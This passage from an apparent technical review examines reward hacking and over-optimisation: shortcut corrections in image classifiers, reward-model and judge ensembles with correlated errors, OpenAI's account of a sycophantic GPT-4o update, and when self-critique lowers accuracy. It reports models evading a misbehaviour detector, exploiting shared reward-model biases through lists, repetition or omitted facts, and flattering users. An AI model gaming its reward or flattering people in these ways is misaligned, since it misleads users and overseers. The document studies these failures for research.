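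Lamparth and colleagues also see substitution in *Consistency training can entrench misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026). Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to different versions of a prompt, and in this case misaligned behaviour appeared outside the area the training targeted. But as the title suggests, the training could instead have reinforced faults the model already had. Reinforcing existing faults is different from replacing one fault with another, so this case is weaker evidence for substitution than the GRPO experiment.

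*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that penalising what a misbehaviour detector flags can leave misbehaviour that the detector misses.

### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had already measured a similar effect in image classifiers, where they could control each bias exactly. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures that each show a car against a background with another object beside it. The classifier has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, so a hatchback usually stood in a setting such as an alley, next to something like a fire hydrant.

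These two cues are shortcuts, features that predict the right label in training but have nothing to do with the car. The researchers tried several corrections that use labels for one or both shortcuts. Reweighting gives more weight to the groups of pictures the classifier does worst on. Another method trains separate classifiers for different backgrounds or objects, and subsampling discards pictures until the groups are equal in size.

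The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a cue doesn't match the car. The last column gives average accuracy when all four combinations of matching and mismatched cues are equally common.

| Training | Shortcut labels used | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 74.1% |
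| Reweighting | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 | 74.5% |
| Separate classifiers | Background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 | 82.5% |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 | 75.4% |
| Reweighting | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 | 74.5% |
| Separate classifiers | Object | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 | 77.4% |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 | 63.9% |
| Separate classifiers | Both | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 | 88.3% |

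Every correction for one shortcut made the classifier more vulnerable to the other. With subsampling by object, a mismatched background lowered accuracy by 60 points instead of 15.

Yet only that correction clearly lowered average accuracy compared with standard training. The others left it about the same or raised it, because they improved accuracy on pictures where both cues were misleading. In such a picture, a classifier that ignores the background has one misleading cue to overcome instead of two.

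The drops may be larger because the classifier learned to rely more on the remaining shortcut, or because it lost a cue that used to offset that shortcut. Under standard training, a matching background helps the classifier recognise a truck next to a fire hydrant. Once the classifier ignores backgrounds, the hydrant can mislead it more often, even if it relies on the hydrant no more than before. The worked example shows this second cause, since the weight on confidence stayed the same. The first cause could matter when developers retrain a reward model on data balanced for length, because the new model can learn to rely more on other biases.

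Automatic shortcut detection had the same problem. One method infers which shortcuts a classifier uses from the mistakes it makes after brief training. After one pass through the data, the classifier relied mainly on backgrounds, so the correction reduced the background drop to 8.1 points but raised the object drop to 13.3. After two passes, the classifier relied more on objects, and the correction reduced the object drop to 5.3 points but raised the background drop to 23.3.

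Li and colleagues found weaker effects in ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark, and standard classifiers learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark to every test picture raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for a standard classifier and by 36 points for one corrected to rely less on texture. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures. A correction aimed at watermarks reduced the overall accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 points to 5.8, while the loss from changed backgrounds rose only from 5.2 points to 5.3.

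The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduced reliance on all the shortcuts together. It trains several final layers on top of one shared network, each on pictures altered to break a different shortcut, for example by swapping the background. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and weights the final layers accordingly.

On UrbanCars, the drops in accuracy shrank to 2.1 points for a mismatched background, 2.7 for a mismatched object and 5.9 for both, and average accuracy was 94.1%. On ImageNet, the method reduced reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.14 points. The method doesn't need labels for individual pictures, but developers must know every type of shortcut in advance and have a way to alter it. A reward-model correction built on the same principle would protect only against the biases its developers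 had listed.

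## Adding reward models: extra signals and ensembles

Developers can also add a second reward model, even without a list of known biases. If the two models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Whether the average is more accurate than the better model alone depends on how accurate the other model is and how often the two make the same mistakes.

### Averaging with a weaker model

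Suppose two reward models score answers on a common scale, and their errors are independent with variances of 1 and 4. Averaging their scores gives an error variance of $(1+4)/4=1.25$, which is worse than the better model's variance of 1. The weaker model carries information about quality, but a plain average gives it too much weight.

In general, let the errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. The average then has an error variance of

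$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}$$

This exceeds $\sigma_1^2$, the variance of the better model, when

$$\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}>\sqrt{3+\rho^2}-\rho$$

The last two columns of the table apply this to a weaker model whose errors are twice as large as the better model's.

| Correlation of errors | Averaging does harm if $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ exceeds | Error variance of the average | Best weight on the weaker model |
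|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 2.00 | negative |

With independent errors, a weight of 0.2 on the weaker model lowers the variance to 0.8. As with the noisy penalty earlier, the benefit disappears at twice the best weight, here 0.4, and a plain average uses 0.5. Once the correlation exceeds $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, no positive weight on the weaker model helps. (A negative correlation has the opposite effect, because offsetting errors cancel.)

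These differences affect the quality of the answers a system selects. If true quality and the errors are normally distributed and quality has a variance of 1, the answer the better model scores highest out of 16 is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a random answer. The plain average reduces this to 1.18, and the best weighting raises it to 1.32.

Developers may not know which model is better. For any set of models, the squared error of the average score is at most the average of the models' squared errors, which is 2.5 in this example. On a fixed set of answers, averaging is therefore at least as accurate as picking one of the models at random. Most studies of ensembles compare the ensemble with the average single model, which is easier to beat than the best one.

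### How many votes a panel is worth

When $k$ models are equally accurate, with error variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between every pair, their average has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(k-1)\rho)}{k}$$

An average of $m$ independent models would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The panel is therefore worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply this formula, which comes from survey sampling, to reward models and language-model judges. They also recount a 2026 study in which Guneet Kohli found that nine leading judges from seven model families were worth only about two votes.

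Setting $9/(1+8\rho)=2$ gives a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, four judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.3. Kohli studied discrete verdicts, so 0.44 is only a rough guide to the correlation between continuous scores.

Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose work Afrin and Shihab also summarise, examined more than 350 language models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. Models with different architectures or providers did not necessarily make independent errors.

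The formula never gives less than one vote. Correlated errors waste the effort of running more judges, but they can't make the average of equally accurate judges worse than one of them. On a fixed set of answers, a plain average does worse than the best judge only when the judges differ in accuracy.

Some ensembles use the lowest score instead of the average, so a bad answer succeeds only if every member overrates it. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often that happens. Suppose an ensemble has three members that are each wrong on half the answers, and no two members' mistakes are correlated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on one answer in eight. But if the third is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong on one answer in four.

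### Ensembles with different pretraining

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models make more varied mistakes if they start from different language models. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the reward data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. An ensemble of five reward models could therefore come from one pretraining run or from five different ones.

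Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels of factual consistency instead of preferences. The researchers tried combining the reward models' scores by taking the minimum, the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation.

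On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, but they often chose different answers. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't.

The next table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model. The system chose from 64 summaries or 32 replies, and the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

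| Task and reward-model size | Average single model | Ensemble, one pretraining run | Ensemble, five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful replies, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful replies, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful replies, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

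Ensembles beat the average single model in every row, and varied pretraining helped more than varied fine-tuning. The aggregation method made little difference, although the mean was usually best or close to it and the minimum did worse overall. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a Google language model that wasn't trained on that data, as the judge, and ensembles again did better.

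In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced over-optimisation but didn't prevent it, and they were no substitute for the KL penalty. With the smallest reward models and a light KL penalty of 0.025, helpful-reply policies trained on single models scored −0.35 on average. The ensemble with shared pretraining reached 0.04, and the one with varied pretraining reached 1.22. A single model with a stronger KL penalty of 0.1 did better than either, at 1.43. The best result with the mean, 1.75, combined varied pretraining with an intermediate penalty.

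Some errors survived because every reward model in the ensemble made them. On the helpfulness task, about half the answers were lists after training against the ensemble, compared with 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict the article. Ensembles brought only small gains on the news task.

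Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how ensembles behave on unfamiliar data. The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training examples. But optimisation can lead the policy to produce answers far from those examples, where all the models may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

### Why earlier results looked better or worse

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, had it label pairs of answers, and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, which started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between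 human annotators.

Two ways of combining an ensemble's scores are more cautious than taking the mean. One uses the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance between members from the mean. In an experiment using best-of-n selection, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, both cautious methods showed no over-optimisation. The mean did over-optimise when labels were noisy, though it still ended with better results than the average single model.

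In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles avoided over-optimisation with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. Averaging the models' rewards was less reliable. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, a policy trained on the mean reward won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained on single models. Subtracting the variance from the mean raised this to 59.0%.

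The results differ partly because the two teams defined quality differently. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the same large model labelled the training data and judged the results. If that model overvalued lists, an ensemble that copied the preference was not marked wrong. The team also flipped labels at random, which adds no consistent bias for every member to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which can contain such biases, and examined the trained policies' answers for shared faults.

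Coste and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide for choosing a single reward model. In one set of five, the model with the worst validation loss didn't over-optimise, while some with better losses did. An ensemble can be worthwhile even if one of its members would have done just as well, since developers can't easily identify that member in advance.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) had earlier used ensembles for a different purpose, choosing which pairs of summaries to label based on disagreement between reward models. Its methods selected 4,096 of about 93,000 pairs for training, but the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen pairs.

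To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a reward model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the right probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that varied pretraining helps, which is consistent with this explanation.

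Gleave and Irving didn't use an ensemble's score to train a policy or select answers, so their result doesn't contradict the other two studies. But it casts doubt on penalties for disagreement, which work only if the ensemble's members disagree where they are wrong. Disagreement may become more informative as a policy moves away from familiar answers. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, disagreement rose to about 2.5 to 3 times its starting level when the policy trained against the ensemble's mean score.

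### What disagreement cannot detect

Afrin and Shihab's covariance analysis shows which errors a disagreement penalty misses. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all judges share and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. With $k$ judges,

$$\text{error variance of the average}=\text{var}(c)+\frac{\text{var}(u)}{k}$$

$$\text{expected disagreement}=\frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{var}(u)$$

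where disagreement means the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The shared part appears only in the first formula.

Suppose a panel of five judges has a shared error with a variance of 1 and individual errors with a variance of 0.25 each. The error variance of their average is 1.05, and their expected disagreement is only 0.2. In a second panel of five, the judges share no error, but their individual errors have a variance of 2 each. Their average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.4, but their expected disagreement is 1.6. A developer who trusted the panel with less disagreement would choose the less accurate one.

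The judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge scores confident answers a point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were a point better. Developers need outside evidence to distinguish these cases, such as human labels or an exact check of the answer.

That evidence can mislead too. If developers measure errors against one stronger judge, that judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. Two reference measures with independent errors would avoid this, but they are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab found that four judges from three model families were worth about 1.5 votes, but this result has the same problem because they measured errors against another learned judge.

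Afrin and Shihab also calculate how far selection can exploit the remaining error. If the average score has an error variance of $v$, and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the score of the best of $n$ answers overstates its quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

on average, apart from any constant error that affects all answers to the prompt. Replacing one judge with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 lowers this limit by about 26%. Increasing the number of answers from 32 to about 530 brings it back to where it was.

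In their most careful experiment, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The small model that wrote the answers was right about 3% of the time. Selecting answers by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The best single judge, chosen using other problems, got 7.5% right, but the interval for the difference between it and the mean included zero. A perfect selector would have got about 37% right. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the mean.

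### An ensemble that did worse than one model

In at least one study, an ensemble did much worse than a single reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies on the mean score of three reward models minus a penalty for disagreement between them. A separate model judged how often each policy's answers beat a reference answer.

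| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
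| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The ensemble did worse on all four summary tests, and in the first it left the policy worse than before training. It did better on both tests with general instructions, where training against one reward model had made the policy worse. (The ensemble results in the last four rows come from single runs.)

The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, so weaker members could explain the result. But when Ono and colleagues repeated the first test with three full-sized members, the policy won only 5.9% of comparisons. That was also a single run, though the gap from 21.0% is large.

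One summary from the ensemble-trained policy repeats the word "help" 12 times in about 35 words. The reward models in the ensemble probably all overrated such text, since the penalty for disagreement between them didn't stop the policy from producing it.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of ensembles. Ono and colleagues were proposing a rival method and included the ensemble as a baseline. They list the settings they tried for most other methods, but not for the ensemble's disagreement penalty. They also compared policies at the end of training. In the first test, the policy trained on one reward model had peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, but they don't report a peak for the ensemble.

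They didn't train a policy against each ensemble member separately either, so the results don't show that the ensemble was worse than its own members. The other evidence of harm is slight. Eisenstein and colleagues ran experiments on Reddit summaries. With the smallest reward models and the lightest KL penalty, the median of five models with shared pretraining scored −1.94, worse than the average single model's −1.78. The mean of the same kind of ensemble scored better, at −1.31. The results have no error bars.

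Adding reward models may not be the best use of effort. In Ono and colleagues' first test, retraining a single reward model on the policy's new answers during the run raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%. Their own method reached 60.0% with one reward model and no retraining. It reduces or reverses the influence of answers whose scores could move across the group average after a small change in the reward model.

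### Adding a signal that measures something else

The members of an ensemble are all meant to measure the same thing. Developers may instead add a reward for something the existing reward misses, such as whether users like an answer. Even if the new signal is informative about quality, it can weaken a useful restraint.

Suppose the main reward gives 1 point per unit of quality and takes away 0.2 per unit of flattery. A reward based on user feedback gives 0.5 for quality and 0.8 for flattery. If feedback gets a share $w$ of the total weight, the combined reward for flattery is

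$$-0.2(1-w)+0.8w=w-0.2$$

Above a share of one fifth, the combined reward favours flattery, even though the main reward still penalises it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

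The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks this probably amplified the shift.

Besides adding the feedback reward, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It published no measurements of this effect and no comparison with the same update without the feedback reward. Its account therefore supports the mechanism in the example but doesn't show how much of the harm the added reward caused.

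OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. None of them tested specifically for sycophancy, and the automated test results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. If those ratings favoured flattery during training, they would have favoured it in the trial too.

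## When critique makes answers or judgements less accurate

Developers use critiques in three ways. A model can revise its answer in response to one, a judge can read one before deciding, and decisions made with a critic's help can serve as a training reward. In each case, a critic can do harm by finding fault with a good answer.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Take revision first. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at the start, $d$ the share of right answers that revision spoils, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The new accuracy is

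$$a(1-d)+(1-a)\,r$$

Revision lowers accuracy when it spoils more answers than it repairs, which happens when

$$a>\frac{r}{r+d}$$

If critique repairs 30% of wrong answers ($r=0.30$) and spoils 5% of right ones ($d=0.05$), it lowers accuracy for any model that starts above about 86%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 69%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5% because it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that a critic must rarely spoil right answers if it is to help a strong model. At 95% accuracy, even a critic that repairs every error does harm if it spoils more than one right answer in 19.

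If both rates stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would move accuracy towards $r/(r+d)$. In the example, that value is 86% and each round would close 35% of the remaining gap, so models that start below 86% would improve and models that start above it would get worse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes constant rates and derives an upper limit on accuracy from them.

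### The 2023 result

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside information.

| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
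| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. That rule makes $d$ zero, so revision can't lower accuracy. Under this rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on the same mathematics problems.

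Huang and colleagues reported only total accuracy for GPT-4's first revision, but Reitich shows that the totals limit how many right answers the revision could have spoiled. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 problems correctly at first and 183 after one revision. Because it had only nine errors to repair, it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 of its right answers, or 4% to 9%. It could have repaired anywhere from none to all of the nine errors.

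A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. In one test, models had to write text that included every concept on a list. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Revision also takes extra computation, which developers could use in other ways. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

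### The two rates are not fixed

The formula is exact for the answers on which developers measured $d$ and $r$. It predicts results for other answers only if these rates stay the same, and they often change with the prompt, the questions and the information supplied.

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both rates for Llama3-8B under three instructions. The model's initial accuracy on GSM8K was 71.0%. The last column is calculated from the formula.

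| Instruction for the second pass | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question again | 8.3% | 44.9% | 78.1% |
| Be confident in correct answers | 6.5% | 32.9% | 75.9% |
| Find errors in the answer | 22.3% | 47.9% | 69.1% |

Asking the model to find errors corrected slightly more wrong answers but made almost three times as many right answers wrong, turning a gain into a loss. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared five instructions across 11 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least.

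Rates measured on one mix of questions can also wrongly predict how revision affects another. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right, and revision spoils 2% of its right answers and repairs 60% of its wrong ones. On hard questions, it gets 30% right, and revision spoils 20% of the right answers and repairs 10% of the wrong ones. If developers measure the rates on an equal mix of easy and hard questions, they find a spoiling rate of $d=0.065$ and a repair rate of $r=0.1625$. These pooled rates predict that revision will lower accuracy on easy questions by 4.2 percentage points, but it actually raises accuracy by 4.2 points.

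Reitich tested this with arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty. Mistral solved each problem, then solved it again after reading Llama 3.2's worked solution. Rates pooled across levels predicted Mistral's new accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix of levels stayed the same. When the test contained only one level, the average error was 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 for rates measured separately at each level.

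Extra information can also make a model spoil more of its correct answers. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and 28 stopped working. When the model also saw help written by Mistral, 100 stopped working. The experiment included no failing programs, so it doesn't show whether the same help would have helped the model repair more broken ones.

Finally, the repair rate may fall as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 17% of its errors on a set of harder school mathematics problems, while GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, repaired 27% and Claude 3 Haiku, with 70%, repaired 29%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer arithmetic slips, so a larger share of their errors comes from misunderstanding the problem. A falling repair rate would lower the break-even point as the model's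 accuracy rises towards it. But the DeepSeek model made only 30 errors, and the 95% interval for its repair rate is 6% to 35%, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Does the result hold for newer models?

It is no longer true in general that models' answers get worse when they revise them without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five newer models. Pooled across models, revision significantly improved results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic formulas, where a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check.

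The next table gives four of their results, with rates calculated from the published shares, and one result from Zhang. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | Before | Spoiled | Repaired | Break-even | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 0% | 73.5% | 100% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH, open-ended | 35.3% | 6.8% | 21.8% | 76% | 47.0% |
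| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 88% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 37.9% | 19.6% | 34% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | 88.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a spoil rate of zero on one task and 38% on another. It also did worse after revision in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time. Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single answer, not with a majority vote using the same amount of computation, so their results don't show that revision was the best use of the extra computation.

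Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) say that repeated revision has inconsistent effects across models, and recommend it only when accuracy is below the break-even point.

False criticism seems to be the main reason revision makes answers worse. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science problems, revision by five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 70% of the cases that got worse, the model had wrongly found a fault in a correct answer. The net loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, which is consistent with the formula if the rates were similar for both.

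Some measured gains and losses come from whether the grader can read an answer, rather than from changes in reasoning. A model may work out the right answer but reach its length limit before stating it, so the grader marks it wrong. If the second attempt states the answer, the model appears to have corrected an error. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates such cases from those in which the grader could read both answers. On the 12 combinations of model and task with a meaningful share of unreadable first answers, changes in readability had a larger effect than changes in content. In five tests of two very large models, the content effect was zero, although measured accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points.

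This may explain the largest GSM8K gain in Zhang's study, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the older Llama3-8B before any revision, so the low starting score probably reflects the prompt or how the grader extracted answers.

Developers can also have a model revise only some of its answers. Zhang trained a classifier to choose which ones, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On BoolQ, always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But on a causal-reasoning test, the classifier kept Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, when always revising would have reached 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the records don't establish that the evaluation data were independent of the classifier's training.

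Reliable outside feedback is a more dependable remedy. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concludes that models can use good feedback but struggle to produce it themselves. However, in *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65% of its rule violations and o3 only 19%, even with detailed feedback on which rules they had broken.

Feedback from running a program helps only if the tests are right. *ExeCRE* (2026) compared methods for repairing code and found that two existing ones often flagged correct programs as wrong. With one of them, ConTested, the revised programs were less accurate than the unrevised ones in every round. The paper's own method discards tests derived from reference programs that it rates as unreliable. It wrongly flagged far fewer correct programs and showed no early drop in accuracy.

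### Critics that review code

A critic can also advise a human judge, who is free to reject its comments. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew which bug the critic should find. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT.

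CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. On code with ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real faults but contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

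$$\text{reward-model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques. They didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments could delete, edit or add to them. These human-AI teams wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but with more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Compared with CriticGPT alone, the teams were about as thorough and made fewer false claims.

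These comparisons used code with known bugs, so they don't measure how often a critique leads someone to reject a correct program. Another test used ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, second raters who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may be a selection effect, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have accepted false criticisms.

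### Human raters and over-reliance

Advice to a judge needs its own accounting. Suppose an assistant is right in a share $q$ of cases. Its help raises the rater's accuracy by $g$ where it is right and lowers it by $\ell$ where it is wrong. The help does harm overall when

$$(1-q)\,\ell>q\,g$$

A loss of accuracy when the assistant is wrong suggests over-reliance, meaning that raters trust the assistant more than they should.

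In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual errors. Their AI checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall.

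The researchers then tested nine forms of help on the less certain sentences, each with a separate group of raters. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked best. On the 280 sentences, it raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

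Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was right 60.5% of the time, so a drop of about 22 points on the cases it got wrong would cancel the gain of nearly 15 points on the cases it got right. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance, but didn't help them when the AI was right.

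Combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of raters who saw the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may account for some of the increase from 89.3%, because many of these raters could have taken part in the earlier experiments. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool had improved, which left fewer errors for the assistant to correct, as with revision. Combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped raters, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate.

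*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found another form of help that avoided over-reliance. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, raters saw its two most likely answers instead of one. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's preferred answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The second answer may help because it is sometimes right and because it reminds raters that the AI is unsure.

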